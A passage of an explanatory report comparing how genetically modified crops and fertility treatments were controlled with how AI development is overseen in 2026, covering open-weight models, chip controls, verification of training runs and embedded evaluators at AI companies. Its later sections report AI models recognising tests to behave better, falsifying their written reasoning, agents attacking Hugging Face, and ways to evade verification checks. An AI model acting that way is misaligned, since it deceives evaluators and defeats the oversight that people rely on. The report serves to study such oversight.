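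Pollen from StarLink corn had probably reached neighbouring fields, and handlers had mixed the grain after harvest, according to *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. Food companies recalled more than 300 products. Growers lost between $26 million and $288 million in revenue, by one study's estimate. Health officials investigated reports of allergic reactions but could not confirm that StarLink had caused any.

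The StarLink recall worked. The developer, Aventis, paid for the government to buy up StarLink grain, and tests in 2006 and 2007 found no trace of the protein. Farmers buy new hybrid maize seed every year, so the supply ran out once Aventis stopped selling StarLink seed.

In July 2006 the German company Bayer told the US government that an unapproved weedkiller-tolerant rice from its LibertyLink range had got into a conventional variety. Both had grown at a Louisiana research station between 1999 and 2001, but investigators never established how they mixed. Officials found no danger to health and approved the rice that November. Japan still banned American long-grain rice, and exports to the EU effectively stopped.

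Rice futures fell by nearly 14% after the GM rice contamination, and thousands of farmers sued Bayer. Bayer lost every test case that went to a verdict (Endres and Johnson's *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination* (2011)). In 2011 it agreed to pay up to $750 million, almost seven times the $110 million settlement with StarLink farmers, while still denying negligence (DW's *GM rice settlement* (2011)).

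Endres and Johnson conclude that developers must now expect to pay for lost sales when a restricted crop gets into ordinary supplies, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But the farmers in these lawsuits had unusual advantages. They knew whose gene it was, the company could afford to pay, and they could claim for the fall in the market by producing an official form showing how much rice they had planted.

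### A fertility treatment by way of Mexico

In September 2016, news broke that a boy conceived through mitochondrial donation had been born to a Jordanian couple that April. Scientific American's *"3-Parent Baby" Claim Raises Hopes--and Ethical Concerns* notes that researchers questioned why John Zhang's team, from the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, had chosen Mexico for the procedure, where oversight was less clear.

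In a letter to Zhang, the FDA (2017) wrote that his team had created the embryo in the United States and exported it to Mexico to be placed in the womb, without meeting the rules for such exports. In April 2016, after the birth, Zhang had asked the agency to discuss a trial and promised not to use the technique again in the United States without permission. The agency declined the request because of the budget condition that Congress had introduced the previous December. Zhang's businesses still went on advertising the technique, once as "a cure". The letter asked him to correct the violations but imposed no penalty.

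Dieter Egli, the Columbia researcher who later led the base-editing work on embryos, told NPR that possible abnormalities in Zhang's embryos showed why the FDA should oversee such experiments. He also said that American restrictions were forcing promising advances abroad (MPR News' *New York fertility doctor says he created baby with 3 genetic parents* (2016)). Britain's licensing system addresses both concerns, although its first patients waited years.

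Travel for more ordinary fertility treatment is common. German law has long forbidden egg donation, for example, so German patients go to Spain or the Czech Republic. Such travel may help keep a strict law in place, because the people with most reason to campaign against it can get treatment abroad.

### What slowed the spread

Mitochondrial donation spread far less than soya because every treatment needs an embryologist, a laboratory and a willing patient, and treating one woman does not make it easier to treat others. Soya farmers needed only land and part of the last harvest to plant, and they gained from cheaper weeding in the first season.

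Patents slowed unlicensed copying where governments enforced them. American farmers paid Monsanto about $7.44 on each 50-pound bag of soya seed and signed an agreement not to save seed from the crop. Monsanto had no patent on the soya in Argentina or Brazil, and Schnepf estimates that farmers there saved $8 to $9 a tonne. Even with patents, about 80% of American soya was of this type, but the patents kept distribution with companies that a regulator could find.

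A hybrid's offspring vary and usually yield less, so farmers have a reason to buy fresh seed each year. India's illegal cotton was hybrid, so it depended largely on seed producers, whereas soya farmers could replant their own beans.

Export markets sometimes punished the spread of restricted seeds and sometimes encouraged governments to legalise them. Japan and Europe refused American rice after a leak. China refused Brazilian soya, but it was willing to accept modified beans with official approval, which encouraged Brazil to legalise them.

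### Open-weight models in late 2026

Developers give open weights away, so nobody has to smuggle them. Amazon released an open model with 1.1 trillion weights in December 2026. Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026) attributes the decision to the mediocre record of Amazon's closed models and growing competition among open ones. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot had introduced Kimi K3, which cost much less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and tied with it in a public ranking of text answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

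Open weights let users run a model privately, adapt it and rely on it not to change. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists these benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and uses open models in its own safety research. The paper adds that once the weights are released, the developer cannot recall the model, watch for misuse everywhere or ban a user, and anyone can strip out the safeguards.

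Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from three to ten months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match scores closed models had already reached. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

Open models lag further behind on some harder or less familiar tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see and prepare for. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind in May (CAISI (2026)). In hacking, AISI measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six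 to seven months in October. All these figures compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test. The full gap is probably wider, because companies keep stronger models for internal use.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can run an equally capable model without safeguards. Sometimes they have less time than the full lag. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

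Such attacks are likely to become cheaper. Epoch AI estimates in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If hacking followed that trend, the price of a $1,000 attack after t years would be

C(t) = $1,000 ÷ 13ᵗ

or about $77 after one year and $6 after two. Hacking may not follow the average, and the formula covers running a model, not training one. The machines needed also shrink. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

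### Controls on chips and technology

The United States is trying to control the hardware. Chinese companies had used advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster ("BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...", November 2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these chips entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in "US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development" (The Business Times, November 2026).

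China proposed its own controls on AI exports on 16 October. The draft covers 23 AI technologies and would restrict deploying certain models abroad, according to AsiaOne's "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (October 2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports, so it would not restrict most open weights.

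American policy has a similar gap. Mozilla, an advocate of open models, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that Washington debated banning them and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* adds that the White House's voluntary safety reviews reportedly do not cover open models so far.

Chip controls have an advantage over Brazil's seed ban because chips, unlike seeds, do not multiply. The controls can delay the next Chinese model if officials can tell where the chips are, but they cannot affect copies of the last one or stop an American company such as Amazon from publishing its models' weights.

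### Easy to copy, expensive to make

| Technology | How people get more of it | Main limit on its spread | Did a recall work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM soya in Brazil | Saving part of the harvest | Land and growing seasons | Not attempted on a large scale; the government legalised it |
| Bt cotton in India | Mostly buying hybrid seed | Supply from seed companies | Officials abandoned the order to burn it |
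| StarLink maize | Buying hybrid seed | Supply from the developer | Yes, within about six years |
| Mitochondrial donation | Treating another patient | Skilled staff and laboratories | Not possible after a birth |
| Open-weight model | Copying a file | Chips to run it | Not possible once others have copies |

AI models spread much faster than seed. At two bytes per weight, Amazon's model is about 2.2 terabytes and takes roughly five hours to download on a one-gigabit connection, whereas the soya needed a season for each 37-fold increase. Running the full model takes several data-centre chips, but a user can rent them.

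Training a new frontier model still takes a huge data centre, whereas a plant breeder or an IVF clinic can work in a modest laboratory. Someone who downloads a model can alter it but usually cannot afford to train its successor. Governments therefore have far fewer sites to monitor before a model is released than Brazil had farms to monitor.

Copying can erode the advantage a company gains from its research. Navbharat sold cotton with the same gene as Mahyco's and apparently did not have to repeat the original research. A weaker AI company can likewise save much of the cost of catching up by training its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation.

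Liability would also be harder to use than it was against Bayer. A gene can be traced to its developer, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. The threat of a lawsuit might still make a large company such as Amazon more careful about what it publishes, but it would matter less to a small foreign developer with no assets in the victim's country.

Once many businesses depend on an open model, a ban would hurt them, just as burning the cotton would have hurt farmers in Gujarat, and politicians would be under pressure to give in. Brazil and India could legalise the crops fairly safely because they had favourable evidence about them. But a widely copied model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be just as dangerous after it was legalised.

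## Can anyone check that the rules are being followed?

In September 2000 a coalition of environmental and consumer groups found StarLink maize in taco shells before any regulator did. They had bought the shells in a supermarket and paid a commercial laboratory to test them. They needed nobody's permission, because the evidence was in food on sale to the public. Outsiders can get much less evidence of this kind about AI, although the buildings where companies train the largest models are far easier to find than a sack of seed.

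### How a laboratory identifies a GM crop

The usual test is the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to measure. A technician extracts DNA from the sample and adds two short pieces of DNA that match the ends of the target. Each round of heating and cooling roughly doubles the number of targets, so after n rounds a single copy becomes

N(n) = 2ⁿ

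or about 34 billion copies after 35 rounds. To identify a particular crop, the laboratory picks a target that runs from the inserted DNA into the plant's own DNA next to it. This junction differs between GM crops, even between two that carry the same gene.

The number of rounds also indicates how much of the maize is genetically modified. Suppose a gene found in all maize reaches a detectable level after 24 rounds and the GM junction after 31. The junction was 2⁷, or 128, times rarer at the start, so about 0.8% of the maize is genetically modified. In the EU, a food company must label an ingredient if more than 0.9% of it comes from an approved GM crop. Smaller traces need no label, provided they are accidental or technically unavoidable. Food may not contain any unapproved GM crop.

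Developers applying for EU approval must supply reference samples and a test that detects the GM material, and an official laboratory checks that the test works. Sellers must also tell each buyer in writing that a product contains GM material, and keep the records for five years. These records are the only evidence for foods such as refined oil and sugar, because refining removes nearly all the DNA.

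A laboratory can find only what it has a test for. In 2015 a Finnish plant scientist, Teemu Teeri, noticed orange petunias near Helsinki's railway station and remembered a German experiment from the 1980s that had produced that colour by putting a maize gene into petunias. His tests found foreign DNA. Garden centres in Europe and the United States had been selling such petunias for years, apparently without knowing they were genetically modified.

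The Cartagena Protocol helps governments find out what to test for. Exporters need the importing country's agreement before they first ship a living GM organism, such as seed for planting, to be released there. Governments also post their decisions and summaries of risk assessments on a shared website, the Biosafety Clearing-House. A country that approves a crop for food or feed must post the decision within 15 days if the crop may be exported. But the protocol has no inspectors, and three of the largest growers of GM crops, the United States, Canada and Argentina, have not joined.

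### Why the test fails for edited plants

A gene-edited plant may contain no foreign DNA, only a small change that could also have happened by chance. In thale cress, a weed that geneticists often study, each letter of DNA has roughly a 7 in a billion chance of changing per generation. In a crop with the same rate, two copies of each letter and 400,000 plants per hectare, any given letter would be newly changed in about one plant per 180 hectares. A laboratory that knows about an edit can look for it, but finding it doesn't prove that the plant was edited.

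In 2020 Greenpeace and other groups announced a test for a weedkiller-tolerant canola from the American company Cibus. The plant differed from ordinary canola by one letter of DNA. The EU's network of official GM laboratories concluded that the test could not show how the change had arisen. Cibus said the change had appeared by chance while the company was growing plant cells in a dish, not through its editing tool.

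The EU's 2026 law on edited plants allows for this limit. Category 1 plants, which could have arisen naturally, need a label only on the seed, so nobody has to test the food. Officials list these plants in a public database. For other edited plants, the breeder must supply a detection method, but officials can adapt this requirement if the breeder shows why a full test is not feasible.

This makes the law easier to follow but does little to catch a breeder who passes off an edit as a chance mutation. Organic growers, who are not allowed to use edited seed, have to trust the labels and the database.

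### What inspectors miss in a fertility clinic

British inspectors would have trouble spotting an illegal embryo edit, even though they can watch embryologists at work and compare a clinic's records with the embryos in its freezers. He Jiankui's team injected the editing molecules along with the sperm, which looks much like an ordinary IVF procedure. Inspectors also visit only the clinics they know about.

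Ethics committees review a written plan and usually do not watch the laboratory work. Trial registers depend on what researchers enter. He Jiankui's case came to light through a register only because he had chosen to use it.

Testing a child later for gene editing is possible but difficult. Every child has around 70 small DNA changes that neither parent has, so an investigator would need to know which gene to examine, and would also need samples from the family. The best evidence often comes from colleagues, though He Jiankui's case showed how reluctant they can be to report it.

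### What an outsider could check in AI

| What to check | Evidence available to an outsider | How someone could evade the check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Records from the few firms that design and make advanced chips | Resale through intermediaries or false statements about the buyer |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, building permits, electricity use | Many smaller sites, or AI chips among other computers |
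| Training runs | Logs, measurements from the chips, reruns of selected steps | False logs, or training presented as ordinary use |
| Deployed models | Answers to test questions | Customers receive a different model from the one tested |
| Internal conduct | Documents, interviews, whistleblowers | Withheld records or silent employees |

Data centres are the easiest to find because training a large model takes so much hardware. If training needs C operations, each chip completes r useful operations a second and the run lasts T seconds, the number of chips is

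N = C ÷ (r × T)

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. With cooling and other equipment, each one takes about 1.4 kilowatts. A 90-day run would then require:

| Training compute | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

The largest of these runs uses as much electricity as about 37,000 American homes. The smallest would fit into a small part of an ordinary data centre, and newer chips do the same work with less power.

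The most detailed plan for checking an international agreement deals only with runs that use thousands of chips for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the task in two. Inspectors must confirm that the computing a country declares follows the rules and that the country is not doing large amounts of undeclared computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers similar ground, dealing separately with locating chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and proving that test results are authentic.

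A developer could declare a run by saving copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculation on computers they trust and see whether they get the same result. If a fraction f of the intervals is false and inspectors repeat k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of the intervals were false, 60 checks would catch the developer about 95% of the time. This assumes that every check works, and researchers still have to develop ways to recognise data and code designed to defeat the checks. Electricity meters could then help show whether the data centre did any undeclared work.

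Inspectors could in principle check a model already in use similarly, by sending the same questions to the model they tested and the one customers use, then comparing the answers. Small numerical differences between chips can change an answer even when the model is the same, so inspectors need a way to tell whether a different answer means the model has been replaced.

### Six ways to catch a violation

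Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

If each of the six layers misses a violation with probability m, and the layers fail independently, all six miss it with probability m⁶. Layers that each miss half of all violations would together miss only one in 64. But the layers that rely on people could easily fail together, since employees loyal enough not to blow the whistle may also lie in an interview.

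Baker and colleagues consider those layers the quickest to set up. People will probably be able to get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, and many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against tampering and evasion. A treaty signed in 2026 would therefore start with the non-technical layers, which are the weaker half of the system. It could still make refusing to cooperate with inspectors a violation in itself, as nuclear agreements do.

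Governments also have reasons to distrust the inspectors. A device that reads the traffic between chips could leak a company's model, and one that can also switch chips off would give great power to whoever controls it. Baker and colleagues suggest analysing the data without revealing secrets and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Better monitoring of how buyers use exported chips might let governments replace some broad export bans.

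### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, outside evaluators began working inside two AI companies by invitation, though no inspectors with treaty powers have entered one. The evaluators can see evidence that satellites and electricity meters cannot provide. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer, tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

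On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working as evaluators.

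OpenAI followed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable. Transluce has six weeks, from early December, to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about it. Transluce takes no payment, and its full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

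Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

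Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the evaluating organisations seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not approved in advance.

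More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders had proposed standards in September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for several evaluators at each company, full editorial control and no payment that depends on the findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous access and detailed public reports at least every three months. A six-week visit falls well short of that, although OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

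### What METR found

METR's reviews show that an evaluator can learn a great deal, though little of it may reach the public. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, without the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

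METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of its public report.

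In November METR reviewed the report's section on AI that does AI research, this time with much more access. It again agreed that the risk had been low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about its redactions to METR's separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not share the redacted material because it might help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

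With GM food, anyone who doubted the taco-shell result could buy another box and repeat the test, whereas readers of METR's study have to trust METR. They have some reason to, since METR disclosed what kind of evidence was missing and published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

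Access alone would not let auditors check compliance, because researchers have not agreed on what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could prove or disprove. A grain inspector can check whether a shipment contains more than 0.9% GM maize, but an AI evaluator has no similar number for the risk that people lose control of a model.

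### Models that recognise tests

The most fundamental difference between testing AI models and testing biotechnology is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Models increasingly show signs of recognising tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In biotechnology, people can cheat an inspector by forging a certificate or swapping a sample, but a seed's DNA is the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

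METR (March 2026) warned that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could weaken Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that it affects models' behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than its predecessor, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026).

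A simple calculation shows how much this can reduce the value of a good result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would do serious harm if it had the opportunity. A test always exposes such a model unless the model recognises the test, which happens with probability r. After the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is

P = 0.1r ÷ (0.1r + 0.9)

If the model never recognises tests, passing brings the chance down to zero. If it recognises half of them, the chance falls only to about 5%, and if it recognises nine in ten, the chance falls to 9%, barely below its starting value. Repeating the test adds little evidence if the model recognises every version by the same clue.

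Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic, examine a model's internal activity or study records of its ordinary work. Those records are especially useful because the model was not being tested when it produced them. But they belong to the company and often contain trade secrets or customers' confidential information, so outside evaluators need access that companies have been reluctant to give. Because models sometimes falsify their written reasoning, Apollo is also studying whether people at OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about how to undermine control.

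### Large sites and small models

Compliance is easier to check in AI than in biotechnology when a rule covers very large training runs. These runs take place at a small number of sites that each use as much power as a town, whereas an illegal embryo edit needs only a room in a clinic.

Compliance is much harder to check when a rule covers what happens inside those sites. An inspector may confirm that 32,000 chips are running but must still find out whether they are being used to train a new model, serve customers or help design the next model. Small models are even harder to check, because a developer can train or alter one on hardware that nobody would notice.

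The boundary between training that inspectors can monitor and training they cannot also moves. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in three years, even without faster chips. Monitoring large data centres can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability beyond inspectors' reach, but cannot prevent it indefinitely.
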